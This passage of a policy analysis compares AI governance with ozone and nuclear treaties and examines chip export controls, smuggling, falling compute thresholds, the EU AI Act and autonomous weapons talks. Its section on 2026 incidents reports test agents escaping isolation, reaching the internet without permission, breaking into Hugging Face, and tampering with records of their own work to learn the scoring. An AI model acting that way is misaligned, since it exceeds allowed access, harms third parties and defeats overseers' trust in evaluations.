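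In their joint statements, researchers mostly ask for the means to act later. More than 1,250 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the world may need to slow AI progress deliberately but lacks the tools to do so, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far AI has taken over AI research, prepare ways to pause that work, and plan for emergencies. They leave open whether governments should impose a limit now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers research topics, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

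A common programme is forming around measurement, safety research and contingency plans, which is roughly what the Vienna Convention gave the ozone negotiators. There is still no agreement on a limit like the 50% cut in CFCs that governments adopted in 1987.

### The 2026 incidents

Governments sometimes respond to a visible event while experts are still arguing. Only five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected.

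The nearest equivalent for AI came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Chan and colleagues describe how they set up a makeshift message board and gained access to the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

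Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Information Age reports that safeguards in American models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Other tests went wrong too. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In August AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own cyber tests. These cases make it harder to blame the failures on one company's carelessness, although they all began with people asking AI to practise hacking.

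The companies paused some of their work. Governments responded mainly with talks, plans and voluntary promises. *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace of development. President Trump announced an AI force on 19 September. The voluntary White House accord, which included a promise that models would not hack into other systems, followed ten days later. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go much further. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that majorities of voters in both parties support it, but Congress has not passed it.

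### Closer to 1974 or to 1985

If the danger is that agents exceed their instructions and break into other people's computers, AI is where ozone depletion was in 1985, when scientists reported the Antarctic hole. Several organisations have seen agents do this, and people now argue mainly about the cause, as they did with the hole. It could be weak isolation of the tests or something in the way developers train the agents. Some experts have become more worried, including Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, who said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

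1974 is the better comparison for a permanent loss of human control. Researchers have proposed a mechanism, but their estimates differ widely and nobody has observed the harm. The Antarctic hole was a large loss of ozone that scientists could measure again every spring. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and people contained it. It showed that agents could escape a test, but it did not show that they could resist every attempt to shut them down.

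A treaty that limits frontier AI would be aimed mostly at the larger danger, and the evidence for that danger is closer to what scientists had on ozone in 1974. Governments acted at that stage only in limited ways, such as the United States' 1978 ban on CFCs in most spray cans. The United States had time to wait for better evidence because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Even after Farman's discovery, governments needed 28 months to agree on the Montreal Protocol. If the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use are right, AI progress could become ten times as fast in 17 months.

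## Whether control of AI chips can make up for the unfavourable conditions

Governments might not have to wait for scientists to agree, or for rivals to trust one another, if they could control something that every AI developer needs. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of them. Many proposals for governing AI therefore start with chips, in the hope that controlling them can make up for AI's poor ratings on other conditions.

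### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give a detailed version of the argument. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs, namely data, algorithms and skilled people, on four properties:

- Detectability: large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts its cooling and networking.
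- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work is not available to another. Nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure how fast they calculate, but they have no comparable measure of talent.
- Concentration: a few companies dominate several stages of production.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four criteria and no other input high on any. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, which is why they want governments to regulate development as well as use. The ratings are judgements, and they fit large clusters best. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre, and that finding one does not reveal which models it runs.

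Governments could use control of AI chips to find out who is able to train a frontier model, to direct chips towards some projects and away from others, and to punish a violator by cutting off its supply. The last use would give an AI agreement a power that the IAEA lacks.

### Who makes AI chips

Most developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The table covers the supply chain for an AI chip, from the machine that prints its circuits to the data centre that houses it.

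| Stage | What happens there | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands) | All EUV machines |
| Fabrication | Factories turn the silicon into processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | About 90% and 10% of advanced contract manufacturing in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacks of memory beside the processor feed it data quickly | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all, between the three |
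| Design | Engineers lay out the processor | Nvidia (United States) | More than 90% of data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s |
| Data centres | Owners install the chips and use them or rent them out | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |

Nvidia has less control over AI chips than its share of GPUs suggests, because Google and Amazon also design their own. But most rival designers depend on TSMC and the same memory makers, so a new designer adds little competition at the most concentrated stages of production. EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers can print fairly advanced circuits with older machines, but less efficiently.

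Outsiders can already estimate how many AI chips exist, but nobody could make a similar count of useful algorithms. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. It put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, using more than 10 gigawatts of power.

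### The conditions that chips improve

Control of chips reduces the number of actors who must cooperate. If the companies in the first three rows of the table refused to supply a developer, that developer would struggle to expand, whether or not it had agreed to any limit. The most important governments would then be those of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But this control covers only future deliveries. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold.

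Chips also improve verifiability, because inspectors can count them, at least in declared data centres.

Controlling chips leaves the other conditions roughly unchanged. Scarce chips do not make AI less useful in war, and scarcity gives armed forces a reason to secure their own supply. A country that accepts a limit on compute gives up the same medicines, software and income as one that accepts a limit on models. Scientists would still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and whether governments should limit training to 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations depends on that question.

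### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear governance also works mainly by controlling a physical input. Physicists in many countries know roughly how a bomb works, but few countries can produce enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make one. Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control. Many countries mine uranium and about a dozen can enrich it, while only one company makes the EUV machines used to produce advanced chips. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, whereas AI chips become uncompetitive within several years, so a country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind.

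The comparison with uranium is less favourable in three other ways. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but the compute needed for a given level of AI falls every year. Each bomb also uses up its own material, while a trained model can be copied without repeating the training. If a country could copy a finished bomb, accounting for uranium would be of little use after the first one. Finally, inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material because the fuel usually contains about 3% to 5% uranium-235, too little for a weapon, but the same chip can be used to run a chatbot or to plan a cyberattack.

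The existing American restrictions on chip exports also differ politically from the NPT, because they offer China nothing like the civilian help that the treaty gives in return for restraint. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls the restrictions the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Ansari also points out that the existing restrictions depend on checking where chips go after a sale and who uses them, but do not provide a way to check.

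### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the rules. *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (Heim, April 2025) lists the gaps in these rules. Nvidia altered its chips slightly to get under the first limits, and DeepSeek used the altered versions. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in July 2024, five months before the restrictions took effect, and Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory for several years.

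In the largest failure, TSMC made about 3 million pieces of silicon for a buyer that it apparently didn't realise was a front for the Chinese company Huawei. Heim estimates that these gave China the computing power of about 1 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Permitted sales that Beijing blocked

In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than Blackwell. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions that followed in January limited sales to China to half the quantity sold to American customers, required independent testers in the United States to check the chips, and put a 25% tariff on chips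 passing through the country.

Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

The Chinese government had been the main obstacle to H200 imports, because it wants companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the 600,000 would have added roughly a fifth to that total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks only about 40,000 H200s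 had reached the mainland.

Beijing's refusal shows a weakness in governing AI through chip supply. Suppliers can pressure a buyer only while the buyer wants their chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The evidence on smuggling ranges from individual shipments to national estimates, and Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) warns against mixing them up. The research group C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments in trade records, worth about $13.4 million. In a single criminal case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted $510 million of servers within a few weeks.

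In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs records can also disagree when goods travel through a third country.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million of these chips. That is within Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips but well above its central estimate. If many of the chips were newer ones, which do more work per watt, their total computing power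 would be higher.

Physical inspections have not stopped the smuggling of AI chips to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) counts about six American prosecutions and describes smugglers who showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of helping smugglers.

In late 2025 Nvidia checked on Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that had bought at least 136,000 chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald notes that in most alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for.

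Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute it could use to train frontier models. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together supplied almost half of China's total compute.

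A new American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on chip shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

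ChinaTalk's model suggests that for every 10% of China's rented compute the rule stops, China's frontier compute would arrive a little more than a month later by the end of 2028, so stopping 60% would give the United States a gain of somewhat more than six months. The rule might stop much less, because it exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app. ChinaTalk believes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides 69% of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest data centres concerned. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during the Megaspeed scandal, and the board reinstated him after pressure from Trump.

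### Chinese production and the dispute over results

Market figures partly support Huang's complaint that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* adds that Huawei expects its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

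The figures don't prove his case, though. China was trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, and some of Huawei's chips contain silicon from TSMC. Market share is also weak evidence of quality. Analysts quoted in the Head Topics report say Chinese developers still train their models on advanced Nvidia chips, and that training on Chinese ones usually takes more time and engineering.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) argues that the controls have held China back, and that without American chips its best models could not stay as close to the American ones as they do. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found supporting evidence in the published weights of leading Chinese models. He found signs that their developers had used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not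 sell to China. The signs do not show whether the developers smuggled those chips or rented them legally abroad.

DePue's finding partly supports both sides. Chinese developers still need American chips, so stricter enforcement could hurt them, but they also got enough chips to stay close behind. Heim offers a way to reconcile the two. He argues that a country with fewer chips can still concentrate them on one excellent model, but will find it harder to serve many customers and run many projects at once. On this view, the controls limit how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is. That matters in an economic contest, but a treaty against training dangerous models would need to prevent even a single large training run.

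### Falling compute requirements

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g every year. A capability that takes C operations to train now will then take C ÷ gᵗ after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3, which Scher and colleagues use, to 60. The table shows how a requirement of 10²⁶ operations falls at both of those rates and at one between them. The last row applies the 760-chip threshold from the new American rule, assuming each chip runs at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

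| | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed after 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Time for 760 chips to finish, after 3 years | 4.6 months | 4 days | 25 minutes |

Today the same 760 chips would need more than ten years. After three years of progress at the fastest rate, a single chip could do the job in under two weeks, and counting chips would no longer restrain anyone. Nobody has shown that progress could continue at that rate for three years, and some of it may depend on imitating stronger models.

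It is therefore very uncertain how long a fixed limit would remain effective. If governments banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall within the limit after 4.2 years at g = 3, but after about 13 months at g = 60.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that experts should meet regularly to revise the limit, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They would also leave a large safety margin, since tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Regulators have also felt pressure to raise thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶ as frontier models grow. Raising the figure keeps attention on the largest models, but a limit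 meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to fall as that capability takes less compute to reach.

### Scattered training and copied models

Controls on large clusters rest on the assumption that developers must train frontier models in one place, but newer distributed training methods weaken it. Several clusters each train their own copy of the model for many steps, combine their changes, and continue. They exchange data much less often than in conventional training, so slower connections between distant sites may be enough.

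A hundred clusters of 750 chips, each below the American threshold, could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days if they could split the work without losing efficiency. Some loss is likely. The American rule covers this case by counting linked data centres together, but officials have to discover the link first. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

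Finished models are even harder to control through chips. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold the weights, though a practical system needs some extra memory. Two eight-chip servers could therefore be enough, and no proposal for monitoring large data centres would cover them. Chip controls would still limit how many users someone could serve, which matters for a company with millions of customers but much less for a small group planning one cyberattack.

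Once a developer has published a model's weights, cutting off chips will stop very few people from using it. Unpublished weights are also hard to track, because training spreads copies across many chips and developers save intermediate versions. Barnett argues that a government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove this to a rival. The rival would then want to monitor the clusters that could run the model, which are much smaller than those needed to train it.

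### Barnett's pathways

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could undo each one.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse international verification; nobody deters or punishes violations |
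| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; developers master distributed training; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; AI development spreads to more countries, or war prevents cooperation |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods make training limits ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can operate and spread without people |

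All five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or models, which people can copy. Chip controls can delay some of these pathways but cannot undo any. The reversible pathways are mostly political, and a government could change its mind about verification in a single negotiation.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how permanent a change would be, not how likely it is. Barnett also defines catastrophically dangerous models broadly, including any that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Governments might therefore pass a point of no return without any visible disaster. Barnett says nobody knows where these points are, and recommends acting early.

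His advice is to keep chip production concentrated, track existing chips and encourage small customers to rent compute instead of buying chips. Keeping production concentrated depends on which exports governments restrict. Limits on chipmaking machines keep the number of producers small, but limits on finished chips give Chinese buyers a reason to fund new producers, which over time could remove the concentration that makes the controls possible.

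### Time gained and rivalry added

Control of AI chips cannot make up for AI's military value, the benefits governments would give up or the disagreement among scientists. It can make large training runs easier to monitor and restrict, which gives governments more time to deal with the other conditions. ChinaTalk estimates that the new rule would give them about six months if enforcement is fairly good. A limit that all the major powers enforced might hold for several years if algorithms improved slowly, but for little more than a year if they improved at the fastest rate Barnett cites.

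How much governments could do with that time depends on who controls the chips and for what purpose. The United States has used its control to stay ahead of China, not to enforce a limit that both countries accept. China has responded by blocking imports and promoting its own chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the November rule. Talk of a future limit could add to the rivalry, since Barnett expects that states might stockpile chips before a ban. A developer that cannot get chips also has more reason to steal a rival's weights.

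Rivalry over chips has not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. The rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

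## Training runs, deployed applications and military uses rated separately

Chip controls work best against large training runs, but governments can also regulate products built from finished models and military uses of AI. A single rating for AI hides how differently the six conditions apply to these three targets. In the table, "favourable" means the condition makes control easier.

| Condition | Large training runs | Deployed applications | Military uses |
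|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Favourable: perhaps ten companies can attempt a leading model | Mixed: very many companies sell AI products, but each government can act alone | Unfavourable: many armies can build autonomous drones |
| Verifiability | Mixed: inspectors can find large data centres but may miss hidden ones | Favourable: officials can buy a product and test it | Unfavourable: weapons with and without AI can look the same |
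| Substitutes and forgone benefit | Unfavourable: a limit gives up everything the model could have done | Favourable: a ban on one use leaves the others | Mixed: people can make the decisions, but more slowly |
| Industry interest | Mixed: developers may accept limits that bind rivals, but chip makers lose sales | Mixed: all sellers in a market face the same rules, but many dislike the cost | Mixed: arms makers want sales, but some AI companies refuse certain uses |
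| Military value | Unfavourable: a better civilian model is often a better military one | Favourable: armies lose little from rules on hiring software | Unfavourable: faster decisions and larger numbers of weapons can win battles |
| Scientific agreement | Mixed: many experts think a catastrophe possible, but their estimates vary widely | Favourable: researchers can measure many of the harms | Mixed: experts worry about unpredictable weapons but disagree about the effect on civilians |

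The most favourable ratings are for deployed applications on military value, because armies have little reason to object, and for training runs on the condition of few actors. The least favourable are for military uses on both military value and verifiability, and for training runs on forgone benefit.

If favourable counts as 2, mixed as 1 and unfavourable as 0, the eighteen cells average 1, or mixed. Deployed applications average 1.7, training runs 0.8 and military uses 0.5. The grades are judgements, and the averages have the usual weaknesses of such scores, but the gap between deployed applications and the other two is wide enough that it would remain if a few grades changed.

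Training limits rate poorly on forgone benefit, but they do not have to be perfect. Lamberth and Scharre point out that controls on large-scale compute could work even if some chips leaked, because a violator would still have to acquire a large number of them.

### Deployed applications and national law

A national law on AI products can work without a treaty because the government controls sellers' access to customers in its country. The country also keeps most of the benefit. If France stops employers from using software that rejects applicants because of their race, French applicants gain even if no other country does the same. By contrast, a country that limits its own training runs bears the burden alone but shares the added safety with the whole world.

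The European Union's AI Act began taking effect in stages in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of practices, including most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order companies to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The rules also bind foreign companies that sell in the EU.

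The part of the Act that deals most directly with applications does not yet apply. It covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Officials had cited delays in writing the technical standards, and more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The EU has shown that it can pass such rules without a treaty, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

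Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China also requires the services' output to reflect "core socialist values". The EU lets most companies assess their own products and punishes violations later, while China checks many services before release. Because each government decides for itself what counts as harm, the two systems can coexist, but a well-enforced national law may do little for safety if the government's main concern is censorship.

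National rules can also lead companies to withhold products from a country. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. The country that makes the rule bears this loss, though it is much smaller than giving up a technology altogether.

National law is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it on their own hardware.

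The AI Act has a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight chips, each running for a day at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁰, roughly 7,000 times fewer, which could be enough to remove some safeguards. The Act also exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users.

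A government can still prosecute someone who commits a crime with a downloaded model, and it can regulate the companies that host the weights. But it can't withhold anything that an attacker abroad wants. National law is therefore much better at protecting customers from sellers than at stopping users from harming strangers. Regulators also have less time to prepare than they used to. Lamberth and Scharre counted 14 months between GPT-3 and an open-source equivalent, and 15 for the image generator DALL·E. Recent estimates of the lag between closed and open models range from four to seven months, though they measure it differently.

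### The talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and no country's law can bind a rival's army. The main forum for discussing weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block an agreement.

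From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on what a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. Its mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair presented it the following week, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that the laws of war apply. It also calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and clear responsibility for its use.

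States agreed on those words but not on limits. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and sometimes fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia accepted the text but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also argued that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. On Russia's reading, endorsing human control would not restrict which weapons a state could build.

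All the parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the first review conference since 2021. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference agreed to develop an instrument within two years and left open whether it would be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

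The new mandate is a small advance because the experts will now work on an instrument, not just its elements. It fell well short of a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but that support counts for little in a forum where each member has a veto.

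Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider a process outside the convention. Campaigners worked outside it on landmines and cluster munitions, but the largest military powers never joined the resulting treaties. The United States and Russia would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way. Such a treaty might still discourage its members from buying the weapons, but it would not restrain two of the countries best placed to build them.

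### Why some military uses look easier to control

Lamberth and Scharre expect limits to be more feasible when the banned use is narrow and clear, few states have to agree, outsiders can observe compliance, and armed forces do not yet depend on the technology. They suggest, for example, that navies could agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how an armed one should signal that it is about to use force. Other navies could see whether a ship followed these rules without knowing anything about its software. But a software update could change the ship's behaviour overnight, so good conduct in peacetime would not guarantee good conduct in a crisis.

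The next table applies their reasons to four uses.

| Use | Clear rule | Few states | Outsiders can observe it | Armed forces do not yet depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch without a human decision | Yes | Yes, nine have the weapons | No | Probably |
| Autonomous warships' behaviour near other ships | Yes, if navies agree on distances and signals | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Small armed drones | Yes, if the ban covers all of them | No | Yes | No |
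| Software that proposes targets | No | No | No | No |

Armies in Ukraine now rely on small armed drones, which shows why delay in setting limits matters. Autonomous warships look easier to limit because navies have fewer of them and less to give up. Targeting software is hard to limit, and an army could describe almost any such program as an aid to human judgement.

### Human control of nuclear launch decisions

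In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment was political, with no treaty or inspections. Lamberth and Scharre had noted a year earlier that an adversary would probably be unable to observe limits on AI in nuclear command.

The commitment may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain by breaking it. A president who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up personal control over the most important decision in government. The strongest reason to do so is the fear that an enemy might kill the leadership before it could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system for this situation, called Perimeter, which was designed to let a small surviving crew order a retaliatory launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the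 leadership was lost. Even then, the Soviet government appears to have kept people in the launch process.

The 2024 statement also covers only the decision, not the information a leader bases it on. In February 2023 the United States published a draft declaration on military AI that called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The version that other governments endorsed that November left this out. American plans to link the armed forces through AI-assisted command systems include nuclear command and communications, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

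In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He could make that judgment because he knew how the system worked and had reason to distrust it. A leader who sees only an AI system's summary and has minutes to decide would formally be in control but might have no basis for disagreeing with it.

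### Declarations without legal force

By late 2024, about 58 states had endorsed the American declaration on military AI, which commits them to principles such as testing systems and training users. China and Russia have not joined. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has also struggled to keep the support of the main powers. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document. The United States and China did not.

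Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, yet the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. They argue that states comply mainly because of reciprocity. For reciprocity to work, rivals must be able to detect violations, which is difficult with software, and the rule must be specific enough for them to recognize one. Rivals would find it hard to tell, for example, whether a state had broken a promise to test weapons responsibly.

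Declarations could still lead to firmer agreements. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 arms control meetings among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, and argue that agreements often build on earlier ones. But many of the rules from that period failed in wartime, so there is more reason for patience than for confidence that new rules would hold.

### How longer inference moves the boundary

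The three objects of control overlap, because a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem. In December 2024 the testing organisation ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of a set of visual puzzles at one setting and about 88% with 172 times as much compute. The gain came from inference, which a limit on training would not cover. Later models passed both scores at far lower cost, so better training still gave an advantage.

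Lamberth and Scharre argued for focusing on training because, in 2023, using a model generally took much less compute than creating it. If a hundredfold increase in inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, a developer limited to 10²⁵ training operations could match, on some tasks, a model trained with 10²⁶.

The extra inference is more practical for someone who needs few answers. If an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ operations and the longer version takes 10¹⁷, a chip working at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second finishes the longer one in about four minutes. That is roughly 350 answers a day, which might be enough for a small group looking for flaws in one company's software. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would need about 290,000 chips for the longer version, instead of 2,900 for ordinary ones. Training limits would therefore still hold back mass-market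 products but do less to stop a determined attacker, who may be the greater worry.

Governments can respond by monitoring large inference clusters as well as training. The danger in the attack on Hugging Face arose while models were running. But such monitoring would miss people running open-weight models on a few servers.

Developers also use inference to produce training data, by having a model generate long solutions and then training its successor on the best of them. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate such data towards a model's training total, which a rule that counted only the final training run would leave out.

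## Which conditions policy could create

The ratings so far describe AI in late 2026, and governments may be able to change some of them. Some of the conditions that made past treaties work existed only because governments had spent years creating them.

### Conditions that governments made

Underground nuclear tests were still legal in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide network for detecting them. Countries tested its ideas by exchanging seismic data in three large trials between 1984 and 1995. Daley notes that the group worked for two decades and that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted concepts it had developed. The group's work made a ban much easier to check, but it could not make governments want one, and the treaty has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have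 not ratified it.

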